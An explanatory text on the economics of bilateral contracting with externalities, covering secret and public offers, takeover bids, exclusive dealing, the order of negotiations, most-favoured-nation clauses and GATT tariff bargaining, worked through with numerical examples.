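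Genicot and Ray's model has only one equilibrium when the principal cannot return to an agent, and that equilibrium has two phases. The principal first makes simultaneous offers to a number of agents, on good but varying terms. It then approaches the remaining agents one at a time, and the terms drop abruptly to nearly the lowest that any free agent could get.

If the principal can return to the same agent repeatedly, there are many equilibria. In some, the agents delay signing, and the longest possible delay grows without limit as the parties become more patient. But the agents must eventually sign, and even counting the good years before they do, their average payoff stays well below what they would get if no one signed.

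### A supplier who competes with itself

Agents know what the others will sign when offers are public, but when offers are secret, a principal may promise one agent favourable terms and then undermine them in a deal with another. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole studied this problem in 1990 for a manufacturer that sells to competing firms, and Segal uses a simple version of it.

A supplier can produce any quantity at no cost. Two shops buy from it and resell to the public at a price of 1 − X, where X is the total quantity they put on sale. A shop with no stock earns nothing, however much the other shop buys, so there are no externalities on shops that refuse. The largest possible total revenue is 1/4, when X and the price are both 1/2. With public offers, the supplier sells each shop a quantity of 1/4 for 1/8 and earns all of this revenue.

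If each shop sees only its own offer, the supplier and the second shop can choose any quantity x after the first shop has accepted a quantity of 1/4. The second shop's revenue is x(1 − 1/4 − x), which is highest when x is 3/8. The price falls to 3/8 and the second shop's revenue rises from 8/64 to 9/64, so the supplier can charge it 1/64 more. The first shop, which paid 8/64, receives only 6/64 in revenue. This is opportunism, a later deal that benefits its two signers at the expense of an earlier signer.

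The first shop can foresee this and will not pay 1/8 for a quantity of 1/4. In equilibrium, neither shop's quantity leaves the supplier a profitable secret change. If there are N shops and the others sell Y between them, the best quantity for the supplier and the remaining shop is (1 − Y)/2. When all shops buy the same amount x, Y is (N − 1)x, so

x = 1/(N + 1), and the supplier earns N/(N + 1)².

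With two shops, each buys 1/3, the price is 1/3, and the supplier earns 2/9, or 0.222, compared with 0.25 under public offers. With ten shops it earns 0.083, and with a hundred about 0.01. Although the supplier is a monopolist, it earns only what N independent producers would earn together in the Cournot market described earlier, because it cannot promise any shop that it will limit its sales to the others.

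Customers gain from the supplier's difficulty because the price falls towards zero. Segal calls such an outcome inefficient, meaning that the parties to the contracts fail to maximise their combined payoff. He points out that inefficiency in this sense has no moral weight when the contracts also affect outsiders such as shoppers.

A supplier can try to avoid this problem by dealing with only one shop, since the formula gives 1/4 when N is 1, but it must then commit never to supply another. It might instead offer each shop a most-favoured-nation clause, a promise of terms as good as any other shop gets.

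### Guessing at contracts nobody can see

The figure of 2/9 depends on what a shop thinks when it receives an offer it did not expect. Segal follows R. Preston McAfee and Marius Schwartz in assuming "passive beliefs", which means that a shop that gets a surprising offer still thinks the other shops received the offers it expected them to get. This assumption is reasonable if the supplier negotiates with each shop separately, but perfect rationality does not require it.

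Suppose the two shops instead believe that the supplier always treats them alike. A shop that receives an offer of quantity x then expects a total of 2x and will pay x(1 − 2x). The supplier earns 2x(1 − 2x), which is highest at x = 1/4, and gets the full 1/4 despite the secrecy. Increasing one shop's quantity no longer raises the supplier's profit, because that shop assumes the other is getting more as well. Many other beliefs are possible, so the theory allows very many equilibria unless it restricts beliefs.

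Segal and Whinston (2003), in *Robust Predictions for Bilateral Contracting with Externalities*, looked for predictions that hold whatever the agents believe. They let the principal offer an agent a menu of contracts and later pick one from it. For example, a supplier with limited capacity might offer a shop a menu of two contracts, one for a large delivery at a high price and one for a small delivery at a low price. If the supplier has secretly promised most of its capacity to others, it will choose the small delivery. The shop can work out how the supplier would choose in each case, so it may be willing to accept the menu without guessing what the others have signed.

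If an equilibrium gives the principal too little, the principal can do better by offering such a menu, and this bounds the possible outcomes. In a wide class of settings, the bounds imply that outcomes approach those of a competitive market as the number of agents grows. Menus do not help the supplier in the example above because it has no production costs, so it would always choose the option with the highest payment, whatever it had promised the other shop.

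### When secrecy raises the total

In the example of the two shops, the parties would jointly earn more if the supplier could commit publicly. Commitment can also reduce the parties' joint earnings. Suppose a company has two shareholders with one share each, and a raider would run it better the more shares the raider owned. Each share is worth 10 if the raider owns none, 14 if the raider owns one, and 15 if the raider owns both.

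A raider who can commit publicly buys only one share. The seller accepts 10, because the share would be worth 10 if the deal fell through. Each share is then worth 14, so the raider makes 4 and the other shareholder gains 4 without doing anything. If the raider tried to buy both shares, each shareholder could refuse and keep a share worth 14, so the raider would have to pay 14 to each and would make only 2. The company ends up worth 28, instead of the 30 it would be worth if the raider bought both shares.

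If the offers are secret, the raider cannot stick to this plan. If it bought one share for 10, it would gain by secretly paying 14 for the second, which would be worth 15 and would raise the value of the first from 14 to 15. The first shareholder expects this and also insists on 14. The raider buys both shares and earns 2, and the company is worth 30.

Segal shows that the comparison between public and secret offers depends on whether the externality is stronger on those who refuse or on those who sign. In the takeover, a shareholder who has sold everything no longer cares what the others do, while one who keeps a share cares a great deal. Public offers let the raider exploit this effect on those who refuse, and secrecy prevents it. In the example of the two shops, a shop that buys nothing is unaffected, but a shop that has bought stock loses when the other buys more, so secrecy harms the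 contracting parties. Segal concludes that legal limits on public commitment could raise the total payoff in cases like the takeover and in exclusive dealing.

However, if the raider has to spend 3 before making any offer, it goes ahead when public commitment is possible and ends up with 1. When the offers are secret, it would lose 1, so it never starts and the shares remain at 10 each.

### Offers that depend on everyone's reply

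So far, each agent's contract has depended only on that agent's own decision. If the principal can instead make a public offer conditional on all the replies, it can offer one set of terms if everybody accepts and another that punishes anyone who refuses. The principal then has no reason to make the terms for full acceptance inefficient, because they no longer affect what an agent would get by refusing.

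In the takeover, the raider offers 10 for each share, but only if both shareholders sell. A shareholder who refuses cancels the deal and keeps a share worth 10, so both may as well accept. If they do, the company's value rises from 20 to 30, and the raider keeps the entire gain. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman proposed a conditional bid of this kind in 1988.

When a contract harms those who refuse it, the principal's harshest threat against an agent is to sign everyone else. In the workshop example, the developer can offer to leave both fields alone if each owner pays 15, and threaten to build beside any owner who does not pay. The other owner agrees in advance to sell in that event, for slightly more than 20. An owner who refuses is left with a field worth 5, and an owner who pays 15 keeps a field worth 20, for a net value of 5. Both pay. The outcome is efficient because the fields survive,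 but the developer collects 30 without building anything. Efficiency in this model depends only on the total payoff, and the principal gets all of it except what the agents could keep under the harshest threat.

The scheme works because each agent believes their own reply decides the outcome, which is hard to believe in a company with thousands of shareholders. In 1980 Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart assumed that small shareholders ignore their own influence on a takeover. Each then refuses to sell for less than their share will be worth afterwards, so the raider makes no profit, and even a small bidding cost prevents the takeover.

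Segal shows that a little noise is enough to justify this assumption. Suppose 1,000 shareholders own one share each, and a takeover would raise the value of a share from 10 to 15. Each shareholder's reply has a 1% chance of getting lost in the mail. If the raider's offer requires every shareholder to accept, it succeeds only when all the replies arrive, which happens about once in 23,000 attempts. With ten shareholders, it would succeed about 90% of the time.

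The raider could require only 990 acceptances. The bid then succeeds more often than not, but a shareholder's reply matters only if exactly 989 of the others' replies arrive, which has a probability of about one in eight. If a shareholder accepts, the takeover has about a 58% chance of succeeding. If they refuse, it still has about a 46% chance, and if it succeeds they own a share worth 15. The raider therefore has to offer about 13.90 and can expect a profit of roughly 620 out of a possible gain of 5,000. If the bid costs 1,000 to prepare, the raider doesn't bid. No other threshold gives a higher expected profit. With 100,000 shareholders, the chance that one reply is decisive is at most about one in 80.

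The general result covers any voluntary scheme, not only bids with a threshold. As the number of agents grows, the outcome approaches the one in which nobody thinks their own decision matters, provided that the expected number of lost replies also grows without limit. If that number stays bounded, there may still be a reasonable probability that every reply arrives, and the efficient outcome can still occur.

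### Exclusive and secret contracts in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested whether people sign away a shared benefit as the theory predicts. If an incumbent has to make every buyer the same offer, the buyers face a coordination problem. Suppose the incumbent in the three-buyer example offers each buyer 1. A buyer who expects the other two to sign gets 1 by signing and nothing by refusing, but one who expects them both to refuse would lose 11 by signing. All signing and all refusing are both equilibria, but the buyers prefer the one in which they all refuse.

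Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, recreated this situation with participants as sellers and buyers. When the seller had to treat the buyers alike, letting the buyers talk before deciding made exclusion less likely and led sellers to make more generous offers. The talk was not binding, but it helped buyers to refuse together. When the seller could make different offers to different buyers, communication led sellers to use divide-and-conquer offers more often, and the exclusion rate rose. Coordination among buyers is therefore a weak defence against a seller who can pay one of them enough to accept.

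*Naked Exclusion in the Lab* (Boone, Müller and Suetens, 2014) compared simultaneous offers with sequential ones. As the theory predicts, incumbents who approached the buyers in turn excluded the rival significantly more often. But they paid a substantial amount for their contracts, and buyers were more likely to accept higher payments. In theory, the first buyer sees that refusing is pointless and signs for a token sum. Perhaps few people reason that far ahead or expect others to, and some may reject a token offer as insulting, as responders do in the ultimatum game.

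Miklos-Thal and Shaffer point out in *Naked Exclusion with Private Offers* (2016) that most of the theory of exclusive contracts assumes buyers can see each other's offers. In an experiment, Landeo and Spier found that secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude a rival profitably. Stephen Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Christopher Snyder tested the problem of the supplier and two shops in 2001 and found that suppliers were better able to hold sales down to the monopoly level when both shops could see the offers than when each saw only its own.

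## The order of negotiations

In 2020 the European Commission bought Covid-19 vaccines from one manufacturer after another. It agreed to buy 300 million doses from AstraZeneca on 14 August and 200 million from Johnson & Johnson on 8 October. After deals with BioNTech-Pfizer and CureVac, it signed with Moderna for 80 million doses on 25 November. Because the manufacturers compete, the Commission could not legally bargain with all of them together. It kept the terms confidential but announced the number of doses after each deal, so later manufacturers could see how much it had already ordered.

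*Sequencing Bilateral Negotiations with Externalities* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) uses these purchases to introduce the question of whom a party should approach first. The answer depends on how an early contract changes the later talks.

### Making the next party pay

In 1987 Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showed that Posner and Bork's argument about a single buyer does not always hold. The buyer and the incumbent can both gain from a contract if the money comes from a rival who is absent when they sign it.

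The lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation* give an example in which a buyer wants one unit of a good and values it at 1. The incumbent can produce it for 0.5. A rival may enter the market later, and its cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Without a contract, the rival enters if its cost is below 0.5, which happens half the time. Competition then drives the price down to 0.5, the incumbent's cost, and the buyer gains 0.5. If the rival stays out, the incumbent charges 1 and earns 0.5. The buyer and the incumbent therefore each expect to gain 0.25.

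Now suppose that the incumbent offers the buyer a contract before anyone knows the rival's cost. The contract sets a price and exit damages, which the buyer must pay the incumbent if it buys from someone else.

1. The rival can win the buyer only by charging no more than the contract price minus the damages. It charges exactly that, so the buyer pays the contract price in total whichever seller it chooses.
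2. The buyer signs if its certain gain is at least the 0.25 it could expect without a contract. The incumbent therefore sets the price at 0.75.
3. Let D be the damages. The rival enters if its cost is below 0.75 − D, and the incumbent then collects D without producing anything. Otherwise the incumbent sells the good and earns 0.25. Its expected profit is D(0.75 − D) + 0.25(0.25 + D), or 0.0625 + D − D².
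4. This is highest when D is 0.5. The rival then has to sell for 0.25, so it enters only a quarter of the time.

| | No contract | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's expected gain | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Incumbent's expected profit | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| Rival's expected profit | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Total | 0.625 | 0.594 |
| Chance of entry | 50% | 25% |

The contract wastes surplus because it keeps out a rival whose cost is between 0.25 and 0.5, who could produce the good more cheaply than the incumbent. Damages of 0.25 would admit every cheaper rival, but the incumbent would then earn only 0.25, the same as without a contract.

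In *Exclusive Vertical Contracts*, Georgiadis explains the result by treating the buyer and the incumbent as a single buyer who commits in advance to a price for the rival's product. A lower price saves them money when the rival accepts it, but the rival accepts less often. If they knew the rival's cost, they would not face this trade-off. If the cost were 0.2, for instance, they could set the damages so that the rival had to sell for just over 0.2. The rival would still enter, and they would take nearly all of the gain.

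*The Role of Contracts in Industrial Organisation Theory* (Bolton 1986) contains an early version of the argument, in a chapter written with Aghion. Bolton compared the damages to an entry fee and said the model's strongest assumption was that the parties will not renegotiate. Suppose the rival's cost turns out to be 0.4. Enforcing the contract would keep the rival out, but the buyer and the incumbent would do better to reduce the damages and share the savings. Georgiadis shows that if they can renegotiate without cost after the rival has made its offer, the rival will offer to sell for 0.5, they will accept, and the rival will keep its whole profit.

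Spier and Whinston (1995), in *On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract*, confirmed that renegotiation alone eliminates Aghion and Bolton's result, but found that the result returns if the seller also makes relationship-specific investments. Bedre-Defolie and Biglaiser (2017), in *Contracts as a Barrier to Entry in Markets with Nonpivotal Buyers*, found that an incumbent can also profitably use breakup fees to shut out a more efficient rival when no single buyer's decision determines whether the rival enters. Banning the fees in such markets benefits consumers.

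A first contract can weaken the next party's bargaining position even if it has no damages clause. *Exclusive dealing in decentralized markets* (2017) describes a 1999 paper by Leslie Marx and Greg Shaffer about a shop that negotiates with two suppliers in turn. When the first supplier agrees to sell each unit below its cost, perhaps in return for a fixed fee, the shop has less to lose if its talks with the second supplier fail. The second supplier then has to accept worse terms.

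### The stronger agent or the weaker one

In Aghion and Bolton's example, the buyer cannot choose whom to deal with first, because the rival has not yet arrived. Münster and Reisinger study a principal who can choose the order in which to negotiate with two agents. The agents differ only in bargaining strength, which is the probability of making a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Whoever makes the offer gets everything above the other side's fallback. The principal pays or collects money at signing, and the second agent can see what the first agreed to. An agent who does not sign gets nothing, whatever the other does.

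In one of their examples, the principal is a supplier and the agents are two shops. Suppose the supplier has no production costs, and that each shop can charge a price of

1 − its own quantity + k × the other shop's quantity.

If k is positive, the shops sell complements and help each other. If k is negative, they sell substitutes and take customers from each other. Let the strong shop make the offer in its negotiation with probability 0.9, and let the weak shop make the offer in its own with probability 0.2.

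With complements and k at 0.5, suppose the supplier bargains first with the strong shop and they agree on a quantity b. The supplier and the weak shop then choose the quantity that earns them the most together, (1 + 0.5b)/2. Because the supplier expects to get 80% of the weak shop's revenue, it and the strong shop count 80% of any benefit that a larger b brings to the weak shop, and they settle on a b of about 0.88.

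If the supplier starts with the weak shop instead, it expects only 10% of the strong shop's revenue. The supplier and the weak shop have little reason to care how their deal affects the strong shop, and they agree on a quantity of only 0.73. A quantity of 1 for each shop would maximize total surplus.

| | Complements (k = 0.5): supplier | Complements: total | Substitutes (k = −0.5): supplier | Substitutes: total |
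|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong shop first | 0.264 | 0.941 | 0.209 | 0.326 |
| Weak shop first | 0.399 | 0.913 | 0.146 | 0.317 |
| Separate talks at the same time | 0.400 | 0.889 | 0.144 | 0.320 |
| Largest possible total | | 1.000 | | 0.333 |

Münster and Reisinger attribute the difference in totals to what they call the partial-surplus effect. The principal and its first partner consider the next agent's gain only to the extent that the principal will share in it, and the principal gets a larger share from a weak agent. Münster and Reisinger prove that starting with the strong agent never gives a lower total than starting with the weak one, whether the externalities are positive or negative.

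The supplier, however, cares about its own payoff, and with complements that payoff is much higher if it starts with the weak shop. The cause is a separate force, the anticipated-externality effect, which is easiest to see when each agent can only say yes or no. Suppose a developer has two units to let in a shopping centre. A unit is worth 10 to a shop if the other unit is empty and 14 if both are occupied. As before, the strong shop makes the offer with probability 0.9 and the weak shop with probability 0.2.

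If the developer starts with the strong shop, that shop usually makes the offer and leaves the developer only its fallback. The fallback is what the developer could expect from the weak shop in an otherwise empty centre, 80% of 10. It does not include the extra 4 the weak shop would pay if the strong shop were moving in. If the developer starts with the weak shop, the developer usually makes the offer and can charge 14, because the weak shop expects the strong shop to move in later. Over both negotiations, the developer expects 12.52 if it starts with the weak shop and 9.72 if it starts with the strong one.

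Now suppose the shops compete, so that a unit is worth only 6 when both are occupied. The strong shop still has to leave the developer a fallback based on a value of 10, which protects the developer from the loss. The developer expects 8.28 if it starts with the strong shop and 5.48 if it starts with the weak one. In both versions the gap is 2.8, the difference in bargaining strength (0.7) times the externality (4).

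With negative externalities, both effects favour starting with the strong agent, so the principal's preferred order is also the more efficient one. With positive externalities, the effects conflict. If the principal's own payoff does not link the two deals, the principal starts with the weak agent when the externalities are small, but either order is possible when they are larger. In the two-shop example, if the shops make offers with probabilities of only 0.4 and 0.1 and k is 1, the supplier again prefers to start with the strong shop.

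### How much the wrong order can cost

In the shop example, starting with the weak shop reduces the total by less than 3%. The loss can be much larger when an agent has to make a costly investment. Münster and Reisinger describe a club whose members benefit from each other's investments. Suppose each of two agents can join with a small investment of 1, which is free, or a large investment of 2, which costs 12. If the total investment is 1, 2, 3 or 4, each member gets a benefit of 2, 6, 16 or 17, respectively.

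The agent who bargains second always makes the small investment, because the large one would cost it more than it gained. If the first agent switches from the small investment to the large one, it pays an extra 12 for an extra benefit of 10, a loss of 2. But the switch also gives the other agent an extra 10.

If the strong agent bargains first, the organiser expects to collect 80% of the weak agent's extra 10, which more than covers the loss. The strong agent makes the large investment, and the total surplus is 20. If the weak agent bargains first, the organiser expects to collect only 1 of the strong agent's extra 10. Both agents then make the small investment, and the total surplus is 12. The organiser still prefers to start with the weak agent, because it expects 5.32 instead of 3.12. With other numbers, this choice can eliminate almost all of the surplus.

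Negotiation advisers such as James Sebenius and David Lax recommend getting the easy parties on board first when the parties benefit from each other's agreement. This order serves the organiser's interest, though not the group's. When deals with others harm the agents, Münster and Reisinger recommend the opposite order. If there are more than two agents and each can only say yes or no, the principal should go from strongest to weakest when the externalities are negative and from weakest to strongest when they are positive. If the agents are equally strong, the principal should start with the one who gains more, or loses less, from the other's participation.

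Unlike in the examples, buying from one manufacturer does not directly change another's costs or revenue, but it does make additional doses less valuable to the Commission. When agents are linked in this way through the principal's own payoff, starting with the strongest agent is better in the model for both the principal's payoff and the total. Here that would have meant approaching the toughest manufacturer first. It is hard to say whether the Commission did so, because the contract terms are confidential. The order of negotiations may also have depended on which manufacturers were ready to sign, at a time when nobody knew which vaccines would work.

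### Fixing the first contract

These results assume that nobody can reopen the first contract. In the example with complements, the strong shop buys 0.88 and the weak shop then buys 0.72. Once the weak shop has signed, the supplier and the strong shop would like to cut the strong shop's quantity to 0.68, which would raise their joint profit by about 0.04. A Stackelberg leader has the same incentive to change its quantity after the follower has moved. A weak shop that expected the cut would not rely on the strong shop's contract to predict how much the strong shop will sell.

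Münster and Reisinger argue that time pressure and legal costs often rule out renegotiation. They also assume that the first contract cannot depend on what the principal agrees with the second agent. They say that such contracts are rare and hard to enforce, and that competition law usually forbids a supplier from making one shop's contract depend on another shop's quantity.

The result changes if the first contract can include separate terms for an exclusive deal. The principal and the first agent can make those terms so attractive to the principal that it would sign with the second agent only for nearly the whole gain. The second agent then gets nothing, however strong it is, much like the rival in Aghion and Bolton's model when the buyer and incumbent know its cost. Since the second agent's strength no longer matters, the order does not affect the total surplus. The principal always prefers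 to start with the weak agent, because it has to share only with the first agent.

### In turn or at the same time

A principal with enough staff could send a separate negotiator to each agent at the same time, so that neither agent would know how the other negotiation had gone. In the example with substitutes, the supplier would get 0.144 this way, compared with 0.209 if it started with the strong shop. If the strong shop refuses in sequential talks, the weak shop knows it will have no competitor and will pay more. In simultaneous talks, the weak shop assumes that the strong shop has signed, so the supplier has a worse fallback if the strong shop refuses.

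For complements, the effect is reversed. A shop that does not know the other negotiation has failed will still pay for the expected benefit, which improves the supplier's fallback. When k is 0.5, simultaneous talks are about as good for the supplier as starting with the weak shop. They are slightly better when k is 0.3 and slightly worse when it is 0.6.

Möller (2007), in *The Timing of Contracting with Externalities*, compares the two procedures when the principal has all the bargaining power, as in Segal's model. Möller finds that the principal prefers to contract with agents one at a time only if the externalities on agents who do not sign are large enough.

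The earlier examples illustrate both parts of this finding. With the two competing shops, a shop that refuses is unaffected by the other's contract. If the supplier makes public, simultaneous offers, it can choose the best quantities for the group and collect the whole 0.333. If it makes its offers in turn, it gets only 0.327, because the first shop expects it to sell the second too much and so pays less. In the exclusive contracts example, a buyer who refuses suffers when the others sign, and the incumbent does better by approaching the buyers in turn.

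### Small sellers, secret orders and uncertain values

The order does not always matter to the buyer. Suppose a developer pays cash for two plots that are worth 100 together and have no other use. One owner can get 80% of any gain and the other can get 20%. If the strong owner sells last, he gets 80 and the weak owner gets 20% of the remaining 20, which leaves the developer with 16. If the weak owner sells last, he gets 20 and the strong owner gets 80% of the remaining 80, which also leaves the developer with 16.

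The order matters if the plots have other uses. Suppose both owners split the gain evenly with the developer, but one plot is worth 20 to its owner as a field.

| | Plot with no other use sells first | Plot worth 20 sells first |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the first plot | 20 | 35 |
| Price of the last plot | 60 | 50 |
| Developer keeps | 20 | 15 |

When the more valuable plot comes last, its owner and the developer each bear half of the 20 that the owner gives up, and the earlier owner bears part of the developer's half by accepting a lower price. So the developer should start with the owner who has less to lose. The economist Jun Xiao similarly found that a buyer who needs goods from several sellers of different sizes and makes cash offers prefers to start with the small sellers.

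Krasteva and Yildirim (2015), in *Information Acquisition and Strategic Sequencing in Bilateral Trading*, note that other models do not support such a rule. In a 2010 model where bargaining can continue indefinitely, any order can occur in equilibrium.

A buyer can also hide the order. Thomas Noe and Jun Wang showed in 2004 that keeping it confidential can be more profitable than negotiating publicly. In the land example with an even split, the last owner can ask for 50, but an owner who does not know whether the other has sold takes a risk by asking that much. If the other has not sold, the developer will expect to pay another 50 later and may refuse. Secrecy can also hurt the buyer. In Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta's model, the developer's threat to walk away worked only when the owners could see each other's offers. When Münster and Reisinger let the principal choose whether to reveal its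 first contract, it revealed the contract under a wide range of conditions.

Even when the order is public, the other side may not know the reason for it. In Krasteva and Yildirim's model, a buyer wants two plots that are worth 100 together. Each plot alone is worth nothing with probability q and 50 otherwise. Each seller names a price once, and the buyer must accept or refuse before moving on. Before choosing the order, the buyer can find out what each plot is worth alone. The sellers see only whom the buyer approaches and whether it buys.

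If two plots are worth 100 together, a buyer who already owns one worth 50 alone will pay at most 50 for the other, while a buyer who owns one worth nothing alone will pay up to 100. An informed buyer therefore starts with the plot that is worth more alone, but its seller can work this out and will raise the price.

| Chance that a plot is worth nothing alone (q) | Informed buyer's expected gain | Uninformed buyer's expected gain |
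|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 6.5 | 2 |

When q is 0.6, the first seller asks an informed buyer for 50, and the buyer gains nothing. An uninformed buyer sometimes gets an offer of 20, because the seller learns nothing from being approached first. The buyer would therefore rather not know the values, even if the information were free. The buyer could leave the order to an assistant who does not know them or let the sellers decide it among themselves. When q is above about 0.71, the first seller has to offer a discount often enough that the buyer benefits from knowing the values.

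In an earlier model, Krasteva and Yildirim found that the order matters only if the value of a single deal is uncertain. They also suggest that it matters less to a buyer who is likely to make the offers, since that buyer has other ways to get a good price. There is little evidence available. Krasteva and Yildirim cite estimates that developers pay a premium for plots they are assembling, and that the premium may be higher towards the centre of the site than at the edge, where the design can change more easily. These estimates are consistent with a seller's position affecting the price, but do not show that the order of negotiations affects it. A 1993 study of job interviews at a large utility company found that their order had no effect on who got hired.

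The order can also lead identical parties to pay different prices. Zhou and Sibley (2023), in *Sequential Bargaining with Multiple Buyers*, consider a seller, such as a hospital negotiating with two insurers, that values extra money less the more it already has. Income from the first contract may make the seller less afraid of the next talks breaking down. If so, a higher first price leads to a higher second price.

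### Threatening to switch

So far, each negotiation has been a single meeting. A seller who can move back and forth between buyers may gain from threatening to switch, whatever order it follows in the end. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2023) analyses a seller who picks a buyer in each round. The seller and that buyer are equally likely to propose a price. The seller moves on after a sale and tries again after a refusal. One buyer's purchase does not affect what the good is worth to another.

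Suppose the seller has one unit, and the buyers value it at 100 and 40. If the parties are very patient, the seller sells to the higher-value buyer for about 50, the same price as if there were no other buyer. The threat to sell to the other buyer is not credible, because that sale would bring in at most 40. If the other buyer's value rises to 70, the price rises to 70, since the higher-value buyer can no longer expect the seller to accept less. In general, the price approaches half the higher value or the full lower value, whichever is larger. The threat to switch therefore matters only if the lower value is more than half the higher one, and even then the seller almost never has to carry it out.

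A seller with several units can use one sale to strengthen its position in the next. Suppose it has two units and three buyers, who value a unit at 100, 90 and 80. The seller can sell one unit to the buyer who values it at 80, for about 80, and then use competition from the buyer who values it at 90 to get 90 from the one who values it at 100. The two sales bring in about 170. If the seller left out the buyer who values a unit at 80 instead, it would get 80 for each unit, or 160 in total.

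The threat works because someone will be left without a unit. If the seller has three units and serves everyone, each buyer pays about half their value, and the seller gets only 135. It can do better by committing to sell only two units, provided it does not say in advance which buyer it will leave out. Abreu and Manea show that, among the commitments they consider, leaving out one unnamed buyer is the best. Excluding more buyers or naming them in advance does not help. A seller that already has fewer units than buyers gains nothing by restricting its sales further.

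The commitment does not help with only two buyers. A seller facing buyers with values of 100 and 70 would get 85 by serving both and 70 by serving one. The predictions also depend on a form of the stationarity restriction. Without it, other subgame perfect equilibria allow prices above or below these levels, even with one unit and two buyers.

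## Most-favoured-nation clauses and tariff bargaining

If a buyer signs early, the seller may later give someone else a better deal. A most-favoured-nation clause protects the buyer by entitling it to any better terms the seller grants afterwards. Governments make each other the same promise in trade agreements, and their tariff negotiations are the best-documented case of many parties making binding bargains in pairs.

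### How the clause changes the next negotiation

Competition Policy International's *The Anticompetitive Potential of MFNs* describes a retroactive clause as one that requires the seller to refund an earlier buyer the difference if a later buyer pays less. Suppose a seller has two units of a good and no costs. The first buyer has paid 60 and holds a retroactive clause. The second buyer values the good at 100, so without the clause the Nash bargaining solution is a price of 50. With the clause, a price of 50 would bring in only 40, because the seller would owe the first buyer a refund of 10. Each reduction of 1 below 60 costs the seller 2 and gives the second buyer only 1, so the solution rises to 60.

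If the second buyer values the good at less than 90, the price falls below 60. At a price p below 60, the seller gains 2p − 60 from the sale, so the product of the two parties' gains is largest when p is half the buyer's value plus 15.

| Second buyer's value | Price without clause | Price with clause | First buyer's refund | Seller's total without clause | Seller's total with clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
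| 100 | 50 | 60 | 0 | 110 | 120 |
| 70 | 35 | 50 | 10 | 95 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 85 | 80 |
| 25 | 12.50 | No sale | 0 | 72.50 | 60 |

Economists had seen most-favoured-nation clauses mainly as a way for competing sellers to keep prices high together. Cooper and Fries (1991), in *The most-favored-nation pricing policy and negotiated prices*, showed that even a monopolist may gain from one, because it makes concessions to the second buyer more expensive. The clause works like the bet in Schelling's house sale. The first buyer takes the place of the third party and collects if the seller lowers the price for the second buyer. The second buyer has no say in the clause but pays for the seller's gain, much as the absent rival does in Aghion and Bolton's model.

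The clause also binds the seller when the seller would rather be flexible. In the example, the seller is worse off with the clause if the second buyer values the good at less than 60. A buyer who values it at 25 will not pay the 30 that the seller needs to cover the refund, so there is no sale and a surplus of 25 is lost.

### Contracts with several terms

These examples involve a single price, which is easy to compare. McAfee and Schwartz (1994), in *Opportunism in Multilateral Vertical Contracting*, studied a supplier selling to competing firms and concluded that non-discrimination clauses generally cannot stop the supplier from making opportunistic deals.

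In the earlier example of a supplier and two shops, the first shop paid 8/64 for a quantity of 1/4, but its revenue fell to 6/64 when the supplier sold the second shop 3/8 for 9/64. Suppose a clause lets the first shop switch to the second shop's contract. Both shops would then have 3/8 to sell, the retail price would fall to 1/4, and the first shop would have paid 9/64 for stock that brings in 6/64. The first shop would lose 3/64 instead of 2/64, so the clause does not help it.

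A clause based on the price per unit would work better. The first shop paid 1/2 per unit and the second paid 3/8, so the first would get a refund of 2/64. This would cover its loss and exceed the 1/64 the supplier gained from the second deal. But the supplier could evade the clause by charging the second shop 1/2 per unit on paper and returning the difference as a contribution to its advertising.

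Marx and Shaffer (2004), in *Opportunism in multilateral vertical contracting*, questioned McAfee and Schwartz's analysis, and McAfee and Schwartz replied in the same issue. Tariffs are usually easier to compare than supply contracts because each product has a stated rate.

### Tariff cuts for everyone

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) began in 1947 with negotiations among 23 countries, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) took it over in 1995. A member commits itself by binding a tariff, which means entering a maximum rate in a public schedule. It may charge less than the bound rate but must renegotiate to charge more. The most-favoured-nation rule requires it to charge all other members the same rate, with some exceptions.

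Bagwell, Staiger and Yurukoglu (2015), in *Multilateral Trade Bargaining*, describe the procedure that countries adopted for the first round of talks.

1. Before the talks, each country sends the others a list of the tariff cuts it wants from them.
2. On the opening day, each country lists the cuts it would make in return.
3. Countries negotiate in pairs, with many pairs meeting over the same period.
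4. As pairs reach agreement, other countries can examine the terms and adjust their own deals.

Under a most-favoured-nation clause, every tariff cut applies to all members, including those that gave nothing for it. Suppose that by cutting its tariff on bicycles, a country would lose 8 in political support and revenue, while foreign exporters would gain 10. A country that supplies half the imported bicycles would gain 5 from the cut, so it will not give up anything worth 8 to get it. The other suppliers would together gain the remaining 5, and each country has a reason to wait for another to make the concession, which economists call a free-rider problem.

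Countries reduced the problem with the principal-supplier rule, under which they normally negotiate a tariff with the largest supplier of the product. A country that supplies 90% of the bicycles would gain 9, enough to make it worth offering a concession in return for the cut. Under the 1947 version of the rule, a country was also expected to negotiate over a product if the participants together supplied a principal part of its imports of that product, even if none did so alone.

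The most-favoured-nation rule still leaves some incentive to wait. In Chan's *Gradualism in the GATT*, a country bargains with several partners in turn and makes take-it-or-leave-it offers. If it cuts its tariff in an early deal, the later partners benefit automatically and have less reason to offer concessions in return. The country therefore delays the cut until its last negotiation. Chan suggests that this is why tariffs fell gradually over the early GATT rounds.

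### Why reciprocity matters

Suppose country A imports cloth from B and C and has promised B a tariff of 10%. If A later offered C a tariff of zero, B's exporters would lose sales to C's. Bagwell and Staiger's *Multilateral Trade Negotiations, Bilateral Opportunism, and the Rules of GATT* finds that the potential for such deals is severe when no rules govern the negotiations.

The most-favoured-nation rule gives B the zero tariff too, but a later deal can still hurt B through world prices. If C cuts its wheat tariff sharply and A offers little in return, demand for wheat rises and wheat becomes more expensive relative to cloth. B then has to export more cloth to pay for the same amount of wheat. If instead A makes the large cut and C offers little, cloth becomes more expensive and B gains without giving anything.

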